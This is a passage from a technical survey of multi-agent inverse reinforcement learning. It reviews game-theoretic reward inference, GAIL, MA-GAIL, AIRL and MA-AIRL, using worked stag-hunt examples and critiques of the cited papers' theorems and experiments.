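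Lin, Beling and Cogill's *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Two-person Zero-sum Games* (2014) turns to zero-sum games, which have half as many unknown rewards. A companion paper, *Comparison of Multi-agent and Single-agent Inverse Learning on a Simulated Soccer Example* (2014), states the other assumptions. Each player knows the other's rewards perfectly and plays a minimax strategy, which keeps its worst loss as small as possible. The test was a simulated two-player soccer game.

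These methods choose among the remaining rewards with a Bayesian prior, a probability distribution over rewards that the observer specifies in advance. With a Gaussian prior, for example, the most probable solution is the reward closest to the prior's mean that satisfies the inequalities. If the mean itself satisfies them, the method returns the mean unchanged. A prior centred on zero would therefore return zero, so the prior has to contain information about the game.

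Lin, Adams and Beling (2018), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games*, drop the zero-sum assumption and treat five versions of the two-player problem, each with its own solution concept. In one version the players cooperate to maximise their total value. In two others they play the Nash or correlated equilibrium with the highest total value. With such assumptions, an observer can rule out rewards that are consistent with the behaviour alone. For example, an observer who assumes that the stag hunters maximise their total value would reject the hidden bonus of 10 for a partner who hunts hare. Lin and colleagues tested their methods on grid worlds.

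### Limiting regret under every possible reward

In *Computational Rationalization*, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011) predict behaviour without first choosing a single reward. They describe each outcome by features, such as a driver's travel time and fuel use, and assume each player's payoff is a weighted sum of these features, with the same unknown weights w for every player. A player's regret for a deviation, such as "take the motorway whenever you would have taken the coast road", is the average amount it would gain by deviating. Because w is unknown, they require that, for every w, the largest regret in the predicted behaviour be no greater than the largest regret in the observed behaviour.

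This requirement can be written as a finite set of linear conditions, although it appears to involve infinitely many. Each deviation changes a player's average features. The requirement holds exactly when every such change in the predicted behaviour is a weighted average of the changes in the observed behaviour. Suppose that in the observed traffic, one switch of routes would add 3 minutes and save 0.2 litres of fuel, and another would add 1 minute and use 0.1 litres more. The prediction can then include a switch that adds 2 minutes and saves 0.05 litres, because it lies halfway between them.

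Many distributions over outcomes meet these conditions, and Waugh and colleagues choose the one with the greatest entropy. It has the form

$$P(a) \propto \exp\Big(-\sum_f \lambda_f^\top r_f(a)\Big),$$

where $r_f(a)$ is the change in features that deviation f would bring at outcome a, and $\lambda_f$ is a vector of fitted weights. Outcomes that players would regret get low probability. The single-agent model of Ziebart and colleagues matches the average features of the demonstrations, whereas this one constrains how those features would change under deviations. Averaging the vectors $\lambda_f$ gives an estimate of w.

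The method needs few observations because it estimates only the average effect of each deviation, not the frequency of each outcome. In a game where every driver has four routes, adding an eighth driver quadruples the number of outcomes but raises the bound on the number of observations needed by only about 1 percent. The computation scales less well, because each step sums over all the outcomes unless the game has special structure.

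Waugh and colleagues tested their method on seven simulated drivers with four routes each, which gives 16,384 possible outcomes. The drivers played an approximate correlated equilibrium and cared mainly about travel time. The method came close to its best accuracy after 16 observations, and counting how often each outcome occurred became more accurate only after about 10,000. They then transferred the fitted model to four altered games, including one with a new highway and one with an eighth driver. Its prediction error (log-loss) was between 2.97 and 3.48, compared with 3.35 to 4.18 for a logistic model and about 2.7 for the true behaviour. In these tests, they scored the predictions but did not check whether the estimated weights matched the drivers' real preferences.

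### When the search is tractable

A full list of payoffs grows exponentially with the number of players. Twenty players with two actions each have more than a million joint actions. Kuleshov and Schrijvers therefore study succinct games, in which a few parameters describe each player's payoffs. In a graphical game, for instance, a player's payoff depends only on its own action and those of its neighbours in a graph. If each of the twenty players has three neighbours, 16 numbers are enough to describe each player's payoffs.

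Kuleshov and Schrijvers prove that an observer who knows this structure can use a linear programme to find, in polynomial time, payoffs that fit the observed equilibrium. The observer needs a compact description of the equilibrium and a fast way to compute the probability of each event that affects payoffs. In a congestion game, where a driver's delay depends on how many others use the same road, the observer can compute the distribution of that number by adding one driver at a time. The result also covers scheduling and network design games.

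It holds for Nash equilibria too, even though computing a Nash equilibrium is believed to be intractable with as few as two players. Anyone computing an equilibrium has to solve for probabilities that multiply one another, while an observer already knows those probabilities and solves only for payoffs. (Freihaut and Ramponi take the paper to imply that the inverse problem for Nash equilibria has no polynomial-time algorithm without further assumptions. Kuleshov and Schrijvers state that a Nash equilibrium is easy to rationalise.)

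If the observer does not know the structure and must infer it along with the payoffs, the problem becomes NP-hard. The proof shows that it is at least as hard as 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for variables so that every clause in a list has at least one of its three alternatives satisfied. Each clause becomes an observed game and each variable a player, who keeps the same payoffs in every game. In each game, an unknown link connects an extra player to one of the clause's three players, and choosing the link amounts to choosing which alternative is satisfied. Choosing a variable as true in one clause and false in another would require its player to strictly prefer each of two actions to the other, which no payoffs allow.

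Inferring rewards may therefore be much harder for an observer who does not know which drivers affect which others. But NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and Kuleshov and Schrijvers ran no experiments to see how hard typical cases are.

### A contest between payoffs and deviations

Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, replace the list of inequalities with a single number. Given observed strategies $x^\dagger$ and payoff parameters θ, they add up what each player could gain by switching to its best alternative, and look for the parameters that minimise this total:

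$$\min_\theta \max_y \sum_i \big[u_i(y_i, x^\dagger_{-i}; \theta) - u_i(x^\dagger; \theta)\big].$$

Here y contains one alternative strategy for each player. The total is never negative, because a player can always keep its strategy, and it is zero exactly when $x^\dagger$ is a Nash equilibrium under θ.

In the earlier example, two hunters each choose stag 75 percent of the time, and only the value A of a shared stag is unknown. If A were 5, each would gain about 0.19 by always hunting stag, for a total of 0.38. If A were 3, each would gain 0.56 by always hunting hare, for a total of 1.13. At A = 4 neither can gain, so the search returns that value.

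The algorithm repeatedly adjusts θ to lower the total and y to raise it, and returns the average θ. The search for profitable deviations serves the same purpose as the discriminator in adversarial imitation. The polynomial-time guarantee requires each player's payoff to be concave in its own strategy, the gains from deviating to be convex in θ, and payoffs to vary smoothly. Finite one-shot games with mixed strategies and payoffs linear in θ meet these conditions. Reaching an error of ε then takes on the order of 1/ε² steps. The observer again has to exclude constant payoffs, this time through the choice of parameters.

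In Markov games, Goktas and colleagues assume access to a differentiable simulator, a program that plays out the game under any policies and returns rewards, transition probabilities and their derivatives. A player's value is no longer concave in its policy, so they rely on a weaker property, that a policy is optimal if no small change can improve it. The bound on the number of steps is still polynomial, but it grows as 1/ε¹⁰, so halving the error ε multiplies it by 1,024. The bound also becomes infinite if the observed players reach states in which the game never starts.

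So far the observer has known the players' strategies. An observer who has only sampled histories must search for both payoffs and an equilibrium that reproduces the data. Goktas and colleagues call this pair a simulacrum. They add a penalty for the squared difference between simulated and recorded observations, which may be summaries such as total demand. Because finding an equilibrium is hard, they guarantee only that the search reaches a point where small changes bring no further improvement.

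The penalty also has a flaw when behaviour is random, because it compares independent draws. A hunter's choice can be coded as 1 for stag and 0 for hare. If the real hunter chooses stag 75 percent of the time, a simulated hunter who does the same has an expected squared error of 0.375, while one who always chooses stag has 0.25. Both hunters always choosing stag is also an equilibrium, so the method would select it over the behaviour that produced the data. Goktas and colleagues' theorem that the objective picks out the right solutions doesn't account for this, because its proof assumes the penalty is zero at the true policies.

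Their first experiments used 500 random instances of each of several small economic games. Some of these games were markets with three buyers and two goods. Buyers in linear markets treat the goods as substitutes, those in Cobb–Douglas markets spend a fixed share of their budget on each good, and those in Leontief markets want the goods in fixed proportions. In the Cournot and Bertrand games, two firms compete by choosing quantities and prices, respectively, and the unknown is their production cost.

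| Game | Unknown | True parameters recovered | Average total gain from deviating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear market | Budgets | 100% | 0.0018 |
| Linear market | Budgets and tastes | 12% | 0.0119 |
| Cobb–Douglas market | Budgets | 100% | 0.0004 |
| Cobb–Douglas market | Budgets and tastes | 99.6% | 0.0004 |
| Leontief market | Budgets | 36.8% | 0.2240 |
| Leontief market | Budgets and tastes | 1% | 0.1949 |
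| Cournot | Cost | 95.2% | 0.0000 |
| Bertrand | Cost | 78% | 0.0011 |

In linear markets with unknown tastes, the method nearly always found parameters that made the observed play almost an equilibrium, but these were seldom the true parameters. Some of this error is unavoidable, because doubling all of a buyer's tastes in such a market changes none of the buyer's choices. The recovery rates are also optimistic, because the search stopped as soon as its estimate came within 10 percent of the true parameters, which a real observer could not check. The rates therefore include any runs that would have moved away again if the search had continued.

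Goktas and colleagues also modelled the Spanish electricity market as a game between resellers, who set prices, and consumers, who choose how much to buy today and tomorrow. They fitted the model to hourly prices and total demand, and it predicted prices with half the mean squared error of ARIMA, a standard time-series method. However, the test period they describe, 2018 to 2020, overlaps the final training data by a year. The inferred preferences could also still be wrong even if the price forecasts are accurate.

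### Noisy players who share only their rewards

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Soft-Bellman Equilibrium in Affine Markov Games*, allow for mistakes but restrict how players can interact. Each player has its own state, such as a position on a grid, and the others cannot affect how it moves. They affect only its reward:

$$R^i = b^i + \sum_j C^{ij} y^j.$$

The vector $y^j$ records how often player j takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The term $b^i$ contains player i's own preferences, and $C^{ij}$ describes how j's frequencies affect i. Because only overall frequencies matter, two cars that use the same junction at different times affect each other as much as two that meet there.

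In a soft-Bellman equilibrium, every player follows the logistic choice rule with an inverse temperature of 1, and the value of a state is $\ln \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$, where Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Chen and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists if each matrix $C^{ii}$ is negative semidefinite, and that it is unique if $C + C^\top$ is also negative semidefinite, where C is the matrix made up of all the blocks $C^{ij}$. If players' habits do not affect their own rewards, the second condition holds only when the interaction between every pair is zero-sum, so it fails for players who benefit from coordinating, like the stag hunters.

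To infer b and C, the algorithm computes the equilibrium for the current guess, compares its frequencies with the observed ones, and differentiates the equilibrium equations to see how to change the guess. It has to solve the game again for each new guess. The observer also needs each player's transition probabilities, which Chen and colleagues estimated from the data in their experiment.

That experiment had two predators and one prey on a 5 × 5 grid, with 100 recorded six-step trajectories from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The algorithm brought the squared error in the frequencies below 1, while a baseline that set C to zero and treated each player separately ended at about 591 on average. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that accounting for the interaction matters.

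That conclusion is doubtful, because the model can produce the same behaviour with C set to zero. If y denotes the equilibrium frequencies under the fitted b and C, replacing b with b + Cy and removing C leaves every player's reward and behaviour unchanged. The baseline could therefore have fitted the data equally well, unless the limits placed on b prevented it. Its large error probably came from a search that stopped too early or in the wrong place. Data from one equilibrium cannot determine how much of a predator's reward depends on the other predator.

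## Adversarial methods: MA-GAIL and MA-AIRL

Most of the methods described so far need the transition probabilities or a differentiable simulator, and some solve the game again for every candidate reward. Adversarial methods avoid both and only require the learner to act in the environment and observe what happens. A classifier called the discriminator compares the learner's behaviour with the demonstrations, and its output serves as the learner's reward.

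### Learning to fool a classifier

Ho and Ermon (2016) introduced this method for a single agent in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL). They describe a policy by its occupancy measure ρ(s, a), which records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, so a learner that reproduces the expert's occupancy measure also reproduces the expert's policy. Ho and Ermon prove that inferring an unrestricted cost from the expert and then training an agent on that cost reproduces the expert's occupancy measure. Someone who only wants to imitate the expert can therefore match the occupancy measures directly, without inferring a cost.

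Exact matching is a bad idea when data are limited. Most combinations of state and action never occur in the demonstrations, and the learner would have to avoid them all. GAIL uses a softer comparison. Let D(s, a) be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert. (Ho and Ermon label it the other way round.) The learner and the discriminator then play a game of their own, in which $\rho_E$ and $\rho_\pi$ are the occupancy measures of the expert and the learner:

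$$\min_\pi \max_D \; \sum_{s,a} \Big( \rho_E(s,a)\,\log D(s,a) + \rho_\pi(s,a)\,\log\big(1-D(s,a)\big) \Big).$$

The discriminator tries to classify correctly, and the learner tries to produce behaviour that it misclassifies. For a fixed learner, the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(s,a) = \frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a)+\rho_\pi(s,a)}.$$

With this discriminator, the objective equals, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures. This divergence measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only if they are identical.

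Suppose the expert brakes at a junction 60 percent of the time and the learner 20 percent, and both reach the junction equally often. The best discriminator outputs D, the probability that an action came from the expert, which is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75 for braking and 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8) = 0.33 for carrying on. If the learner's reward is log D, the reward for braking is 0.81 higher than for carrying on, so the learner starts to brake more.

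In practice both the policy and the discriminator are neural networks. The algorithm alternates between collecting new behaviour from the learner, improving the discriminator on it, and changing the policy by a small, limited step. Ho and Ermon tested it on nine simulated control tasks. On the hardest, making a humanoid walk, it matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while behavioural cloning (predicting the expert's action from the state by supervised learning) never got above 60 percent of the expert's performance. However, GAIL needed about as many trials in the environment as it had taken to train the expert from the true reward.

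### Why a perfect discriminator carries no reward

Once the learner at the junction also brakes 60 percent of the time, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 for both actions. The reward log D is then −0.69 whatever the learner does. The same holds for every state and action when imitation is perfect, so a new agent trained on the finished discriminator would have no reason to prefer one behaviour over another.

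The discriminator's output therefore gives the learner a direction for improvement, based on how it currently differs from the expert, and this signal vanishes once the two no longer differ. If training stops before then, the discriminator contains some information about the expert's preferences, but how much depends on when training stopped.

Ho and Ermon's full objective also includes a bonus for random behaviour, which would prevent this collapse. With the bonus, the learner stops slightly short of matching the expert, where the discriminator's remaining reward for expert-like behaviour balances the bonus for randomness. But Ho and Ermon set the bonus to zero in all but one of their tasks.

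### One discriminator per agent

Song, Ren and colleagues (2018) extended GAIL to Markov games in *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. Their method, MA-GAIL, trains a policy for each agent. In its general form, it also trains a discriminator $D_i(s, a_i)$ for each agent, which compares that agent's behaviour with that of the expert in the same role.

The derivation starts from the Nash condition. For given rewards, it compares what each expert earns with the most that expert could earn by changing only its own policy. Summed over the experts, the difference is the total gain from deviating that Goktas and colleagues minimise, with an added entropy bonus. Computing it would require training a learner alongside the experts, but the observer has only recordings of them. Song and colleagues therefore train the learners with one another and match their joint behaviour to the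 recordings. They show that both versions have the same solution once the entropy bonus is gone, with every learner copying its expert. Before that point the two can differ, because each learner is adapting to partners that are only half trained.

The theorem that links this imitation to inferred rewards assumes that the rewards have only one equilibrium, but the stag hunt has more than one. Learners may still copy two stag hunters successfully, because the discriminators compare their behaviour with recordings of stag hunting, but the theorem doesn't then link the imitation to a reward.

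An observer who knows something about the agents' interests can build that knowledge into the discriminators. If the agents share one reward, a single centralised discriminator scores their joint behaviour. If the observer knows nothing about their interests, the decentralised version gives each agent its own discriminator, which takes only that agent's observations and actions as input. These discriminators still influence one another because the learners share an environment.

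The zero-sum version, for two players with opposite rewards, relies on an inequality. At a Nash equilibrium, player 1 does at least as well if a learner replaces the expert playing as player 2, and no better if a learner replaces the expert playing as player 1. A single discriminator acts as player 1's reward. Training raises its output when an expert player 1 faces a learner and lowers it when a learner faces an expert player 2. The recordings contain no such mixed matches, so Song and colleagues pair expert and learner trajectories as inputs to the discriminator.

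Song and colleagues tested MA-GAIL in particle worlds, where a few discs move around a plane containing landmarks. In keep-away, one agent tries to reach a target landmark and an adversary tries to stop it. In predator–prey, three slow chasers pursue a faster agent. Because a learner's score in such games depends on its opponent, they had each method play against behavioural cloning in both roles. The table shows the agent's average reward, so lower values are better for the adversary.

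| Method | Keep-away, as agent | Keep-away, as adversary | Predator–prey, as prey | Predator–prey, as chasers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 24.22 | 24.22 | −93.20 | −93.20 |
| GAIL, each agent separately | 26.22 | 24.04 | −90.55 | −93.71 |
| MA-GAIL, centralised | 26.61 | 23.28 | −91.36 | −93.75 |
| MA-GAIL, decentralised | 28.73 | 23.56 | −85.00 | −95.22 |
| MA-GAIL, zero-sum | 27.80 | 23.19 | −89.4 | −95.48 |

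The centralised version assumes a shared reward, which is wrong here, and it does worse than the decentralised version in three of the four columns. It does slightly better in the cooperative tasks, where the assumption is right. With 200 demonstrations, it reaches the expert's level in a task where one agent tells another which landmark to go to, while behavioural cloning is still well below that level with 400.

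In another test, two-legged walkers carried a long plank. The experts had walked on flat ground with heavy weights, while the imitators had to walk on bumpy ground with lighter ones. With ten demonstrations, behavioural cloning failed 39.8 percent of the time and centralised MA-GAIL 26.2 percent. The lower failure rate is weak evidence that MA-GAIL learned more about the task from the demonstrations, because its learners practised on the bumpy ground and the cloned ones did not.

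### Moving the reward out of the discriminator's output

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, solved the problem of the vanishing reward for a single agent. Their method, AIRL, builds the learner's own action probability q(a | s) into the discriminator:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + q(a \mid s)}.$$

Only the function f has to be learned, since q is known. The learner's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a) − log q(a | s). To maximise it, the learner has to balance collecting high values of f against keeping its behaviour random. The same trade-off produces the noisy choice rule of the maximum entropy model.

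Suppose f = 0 for some action and the learner takes it a quarter of the time, so q = 0.25. Then D = 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, and the training signal is log 0.8 − log 0.2 = 1.39. Because the signal is positive, training makes the learner take the action more often. If the expert also takes it a quarter of the time, D is too high, and training lowers f until D = 0.5 and the signal is zero, at f = log 0.25 = −1.39. The discriminator's output is again uninformative, but f now equals the logarithm of the expert's action probability.

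That is still not much of a reward. An agent that maximises the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities is simply being paid to copy the expert. Fu and colleagues therefore split f in two:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s,a) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

Here g is the estimated reward and the rest is a shaping term of the kind described earlier, with the sign of h reversed. The h terms are meant to capture the value of reaching good states, leaving g with the reward itself.

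Whether this works depends on the inputs to g. A driver at a fork might turn left, towards a shop, 90 percent of the time and right, towards a dead end, 10 percent, so the log-odds of turning left are 2.2. If g depends only on the state, it has the same value for both turns, so the difference has to come from h, which must be higher at the shop. The model then explains the driver's choice by where the roads lead. If g can also depend on the action, it may instead assign 2.2 to turning left. An agent trained on that reward would keep turning left even after the shop had moved.

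Fu and colleagues prove that g recovers the true reward up to a constant if g and the true reward both depend only on the state, the environment is deterministic, and its states are sufficiently connected.

### Players who revise in turn

Yu and colleagues extend this approach to Markov games in MA-AIRL. They need a formula for how likely a joint behaviour is under candidate rewards, and neither Nash nor quantal response equilibrium provides one. Both define equilibrium through conditions that the policies must satisfy, which the observer would have to solve first. They instead introduce the logistic stochastic best response equilibrium, which they define by a procedure.

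In a one-shot game, the procedure starts with any choice of actions. The players then take turns to revise. When player i's turn comes, it looks at the others' current actions $a_{-i}$ and picks a new action with probability

$$P_i(a_i \mid a_{-i}) = \frac{e^{\lambda r_i(a_i, a_{-i})}}{\sum_{a_i'} e^{\lambda r_i(a_i', a_{-i})}},$$

where λ is the inverse temperature. The others then do the same, over and over. The frequencies of the joint actions settle down to a resting distribution that does not depend on where the players started, and this distribution is the equilibrium.

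In the original stag hunt with λ = 1, a hunter whose partner currently hunts stag compares 4 for stag with 3 for hare and chooses stag 73 percent of the time. If the partner hunts hare, stag yields 0 and hare still yields 3, so the hunter chooses stag 5 percent of the time. After many revisions, both hunt stag 11 percent of the time, both hunt hare 81 percent, and each of the two mismatches occurs 4 percent of the time. Under quantal response equilibrium with the same λ, both hunt stag less than half a percent of the time. The results differ because revising players respond to their partner's current action, which makes their actions correlated, while players in a quantal response equilibrium respond to what their partner does on average.

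For a game with several time steps, the construction works backwards. At the last step, the players revise their actions using only their immediate rewards. At each earlier step, they also count the value they expect from the equilibrium at later steps, including a bonus for randomness.

Yu and colleagues assume that the experts' policies form a unique equilibrium of this kind. In a finite game with a fixed order of revision, uniqueness requires almost no further assumptions, because every joint action can eventually lead to every other. But the concept rules out behaviour that real players may settle into. With λ = 4, the stag hunt has a quantal response equilibrium in which the hunters choose stag 97 percent of the time. Hunters who keep revising their choices would also stick with stag for a while, but sooner or later one would switch by mistake, the other would follow, and they would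 almost never return to stag. In the resting distribution, both hunt stag only 0.03 percent of the time.

### From one joint likelihood to many small ones

To fit the rewards, an observer would like to choose the parameters ω that make the recorded trajectories most probable. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the chance of the starting state, the transition probabilities and the joint policy at each step. Only the joint policy depends on the rewards, so the task reduces to

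$$\max_\omega \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi(a^t \mid s^t; \omega)\Big].$$

The joint policy π is the stationary distribution, which has no general formula. The observer would have to compute it separately for every state, time step and candidate reward.

Yu and colleagues replace the joint probability with a product of conditional ones, a device known in statistics as pseudolikelihood:

$$\log \pi(a \mid s) \;\longrightarrow\; \sum_i \log \pi_i(a_i \mid a_{-i}, s).$$

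Each factor is the probability of one agent's action given everyone else's, which is the rule agents use to revise their actions. In a one-shot game, normalising a factor requires a sum over only that agent's actions rather than all joint actions.

The product of the conditionals is not equal to the joint probability. In the stag hunt with λ = 1, the joint probability of two stags is 0.11, whereas the product is 0.73 × 0.73 = 0.53. But with enough data, both lead to the same rewards. Suppose an observer has a long record of the revising hunters and knows every reward except A, the value of a shared stag. When one hunter chose stag, the other did too 73 percent of the time, which is a log-odds of 1. Hare is worth 3, so the observer can infer that A is 4 without computing the resting distribution.

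With many time steps, the sum over all trajectories, which also appears in the maximum entropy model, is still hard to compute. The adversarial method avoids computing it directly. Improving the likelihood means raising the reward of what the experts did and lowering the reward of what the current reward function predicts they would do. The observer can't sample those predictions directly, but a learner trained on the current reward behaves approximately as predicted. Training a discriminator of Fu and colleagues' form then makes both adjustments, raising f on the demonstrations and lowering it on the learner's behaviour.

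### The training loop

MA-AIRL gives each agent i a policy $q_i$, a reward estimate $g_i$ and a shaping function $h_i$, and repeats four steps:

1. Let all the learners act together in the environment and record what happens.
2. For each agent, adjust $g_i$ and $h_i$ so that the discriminator better separates the agent's recent behaviour from that of its expert.
3. Compute the agent's reward for each recorded step, using either $g_i$ or log $D_i$ − log(1 − $D_i$).
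4. Improve each policy on these rewards by multi-agent reinforcement learning.

After training, the policies $q_i$ imitate the experts and the functions $g_i$ are the inferred rewards. The method does not use the transition probabilities, but it needs an environment or simulator in which all the learners can practise, so it cannot be applied to many recordings of real traffic or animals. As with MA-GAIL, the learners start from policies trained by behavioural cloning, which shortens the practice.

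### Results in the particle worlds

Yu and colleagues compared MA-AIRL with MA-GAIL in three particle worlds: cooperative navigation, where three agents have to cover three landmarks; cooperative communication, where a speaker that cannot move has to guide a listener to the right landmark; and keep-away. Each method received 200 demonstrations of 50 steps, and neither had information on whether the agents were cooperating or competing. The table gives the average return in the cooperative tasks.

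| | Cooperative navigation | Cooperative communication |
|---|---|---|
| Random behaviour | −391.3 | −125.8 |
| MA-GAIL | −52.8 | −12.81 |
| MA-AIRL | −47.5 | −12.73 |
| Expert | −43.2 | −12.71 |

In the navigation task, MA-GAIL closes 97 percent of the gap between random and expert behaviour, and MA-AIRL more than halves the remaining gap. In the communication task, both methods match the expert to within the variation between training runs.

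The keep-away results are harder to interpret. The expert agent's return was −6.80 against the expert adversary, −6.92 against the adversary trained by MA-GAIL, and −7.37 against the one trained by MA-AIRL. Yu and colleagues count a lower return as the better result, since the adversary's goal is to make the agent do badly. But a faithful copy of the expert adversary would have left the agent's return at −6.80. If the game is zero-sum, an adversary that does better than the expert also suggests that the experts had not reached an equilibrium.

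Yu and colleagues checked the inferred rewards by comparing them with the true ones trajectory by trajectory. They report the linear correlation and the rank correlation, which measures only whether the two rewards put the trajectories in the same order. For MA-GAIL they used log D as the reward.

| Task | Measure | MA-GAIL | MA-AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation | Linear | 0.56 | 0.88 |
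| | Rank | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Cooperative communication | Linear | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| | Rank | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Keep-away, average of both players | Linear | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| | Rank | 0.54 | 0.72 |

In navigation, the correlation for MA-GAIL started high but fell sharply during training, while the correlation for MA-AIRL stayed high, as expected from the argument about perfect discriminators. A perfect discriminator's constant output would have had no correlation with anything, so MA-GAIL's discriminators were evidently still far from perfect when training stopped.

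MA-AIRL's rewards are clearly closer to the true rewards, but in keep-away they are not very close. With a linear correlation of 0.69, the inferred reward accounts for about half of the variation in the true returns. The adversary's inferred reward orders trajectories almost correctly (rank correlation 0.91), but the rank correlation is only 0.53 for the agent trying to reach the target.

### When the players' choice rules conflict

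The step from the joint likelihood to the product of conditionals requires a joint distribution whose conditional probabilities are the players' own choice rules. Many games have no such distribution. Yu and colleagues point out that one exists when the agents share a reward. One also exists in the stag hunt. For two players with two actions each, it exists only if each player's action shifts the other's log-odds by the same amount, which never happens when their interests are directly opposed and their choices affect each other.

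Pseudolikelihood can get a player's preference backwards, as a coin-matching game shows. Each player shows heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ, and player 2 has the opposite reward. With λ = 1, whichever player revises gets the outcome it wants 88 percent of the time. If player 2 always revises last before each recording, the coins differ in 88 percent of the records. The pseudolikelihood for player 1 is based on player 1's coin given player 2's. Because the coins usually differ, maximizing it gives the estimate that player 1 prefers a mismatch by 2 units, when player 1 actually prefers a match by 2 units. Even with unlimited data, the observer would conclude that the two opponents were cooperating.

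Yu and colleagues state a theorem that maximizing the pseudolikelihood recovers the correct rewards given enough data. But the proof treats the players' choice rules as the conditional probabilities of the stationary distribution, which is true only if the rules are compatible. For incompatible rules, they cite results showing that the procedure works well when the conditionals come from fitting a large dataset. Those results concern several models of the same data, whereas the conflict here comes from the players' rewards, so more data does not reduce it.

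### Conditional in theory, independent in practice

The theory also covers agents whose actions depend on the other agents' current actions, but the implementation does not. Each learner's policy, $q_i(a_i \mid s)$, depends only on the state, and the algorithm's reward estimate, $g_i(s, a_i)$, leaves out the other agents' actions.

The stag hunters show how much information this can lose. Under the theory, the record of revising hunters with λ = 1 reveals that stag is worth 1 more than hare when the partner hunts stag and 3 less when the partner hunts hare. The implementation uses only the frequency with which each hunter chooses stag, which is 15 percent. When its discriminators reach 0.5, f equals the logarithm of the choice frequencies, so the inferred reward favours hare by 1.7 whatever the partner does. This reward would give two new agents no incentive to hunt stag together, even if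 their choices were far less noisy. The form of the reward makes this averaging problem, described in the section on what observed play can reveal, unavoidable here.

The experiments could not expose this weakness. Yu and colleagues trained their experts with the same multi-agent algorithm as the learners, so the experts also chose their actions independently given what they observed. The experts did not reach their behaviour by revising their actions in turn, either. The good results therefore show that the algorithm works on independent agents trained by reinforcement learning, but they provide little support for the equilibrium concept behind it.

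Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Agent Interactions Modeling with Correlated Policies*, criticise both MA-GAIL and MA-AIRL for assuming independent policies. In their method, CoDAIL, each discriminator takes the joint action as input, so the inferred reward can depend on what the other agents do. Each agent also learns a model of the others, uses it to predict their next actions, and chooses its own action in response. This does not fully restore the correlation, because each agent makes its own prediction at run time without seeing the others' actual choices, so their actions are still independent given the state. For example, two drivers at a crossing without a visible traffic light would each guess what the other will do, and sometimes both would drive into the crossing.

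### Correlation and transfer

People who infer a reward usually want to use it in a new situation, with different roads, different partners or a different robot. Yu and colleagues measured correlation only on trajectories from the environment in which the rewards were learned, so they did not test this. A reward can score well on their measure without capturing the agents' goals. For the driver who turns left towards the shop, a reward for turning left correlates perfectly with a reward for reaching the shop, but the two can favour different turns if the shop moves.

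A low correlation would not prove a reward wrong, since shaping can change reward values without changing behaviour. Correlation also ignores the scale of the rewards, which affects the behaviour of players who choose actions noisily.

Fu and colleagues did run transfer tests, but only with a single agent. In one, they learned a reward from an agent that walked around a wall to reach a goal, then moved the wall to block that route. Agents trained on a reward that depended only on the state reached the goal consistently, while those trained on a reward that also depended on the action went back to the blocked path. In another test, they disabled two legs of a four-legged robot. Training on the state-only reward gave a score of 130, less than half the 316 achieved by training on the true reward. A policy copied by GAIL scored −59.

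MA-AIRL's reward estimate depends on the action, so it is the type that failed these tests. The estimate can be restricted to depend only on the state, but it then can't represent any part of the true reward that depends on actions, such as a penalty for effort. When Fu and colleagues tested imitation without changing the environment, this restriction cut the score on a running task from 1,840 to 892.

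Even with the restriction, the single-agent guarantee would not carry over to games. Fu and colleagues' proof requires a deterministic environment, but in a game the next state is uncertain to each agent even when the rules are deterministic, because the other agents may act randomly. Suppose a driver accelerates and ends up either ahead of a neighbour or level with it, depending on what the neighbour does. For the discriminator to be perfect, f must equal the logarithm of the driver's probability of accelerating in both cases. Since g is the same in both, h must have the same value at both outcomes. If such pairs of outcomes link all the states, h is constant and can't absorb anything. A reward estimate that depends on the action then becomes the logarithm of the expert's policy again, and one that depends only on the state cannot make the discriminator perfect.

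*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) also notes that in random environments AIRL's discriminator may never reach 0.5 and its shaping term may not be identifiable. In Fu and colleagues' smallest experiment, which had 16 states and random transitions, the state-only version still recovered the true reward. The version that included actions did not, and after the transitions were changed, agents trained on its reward did only slightly better than random.

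More varied demonstrations can also produce a reward that transfers. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier proofs that transfer is possible when an expert demonstrates the task in environments with sufficiently different dynamics. Because demonstrations are hard to collect, its method selects each new environment based on the remaining uncertainty about the reward. The paper considers a single expert. In a game, the other players' policies would generally have to vary across demonstrations too, whereas MA-AIRL learns from one group of experts playing one another in one environment.

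## Alternatives to adversarial training

Adversarial methods train rewards and policies against each other, so a change in the reward alters what the policies should do, and a change in a policy alters what the discriminators have to detect. *Inverse Factorized Soft Q-Learning for Cooperative Multi-agent Imitation Learning* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2024) attributes the resulting instability to biased, high-variance gradient estimates. MA-AIRL also needs a simulator to train its policies. Newer methods avoid one or both of these problems.

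### Learning values and reading off the reward

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, remove the contest for a single agent by learning one function, an approach called inverse soft Q-learning. Q(s, a) is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows the logistic choice rule afterwards, including a bonus for randomness. With an inverse temperature of 1, Q determines both the policy and the value of each state:

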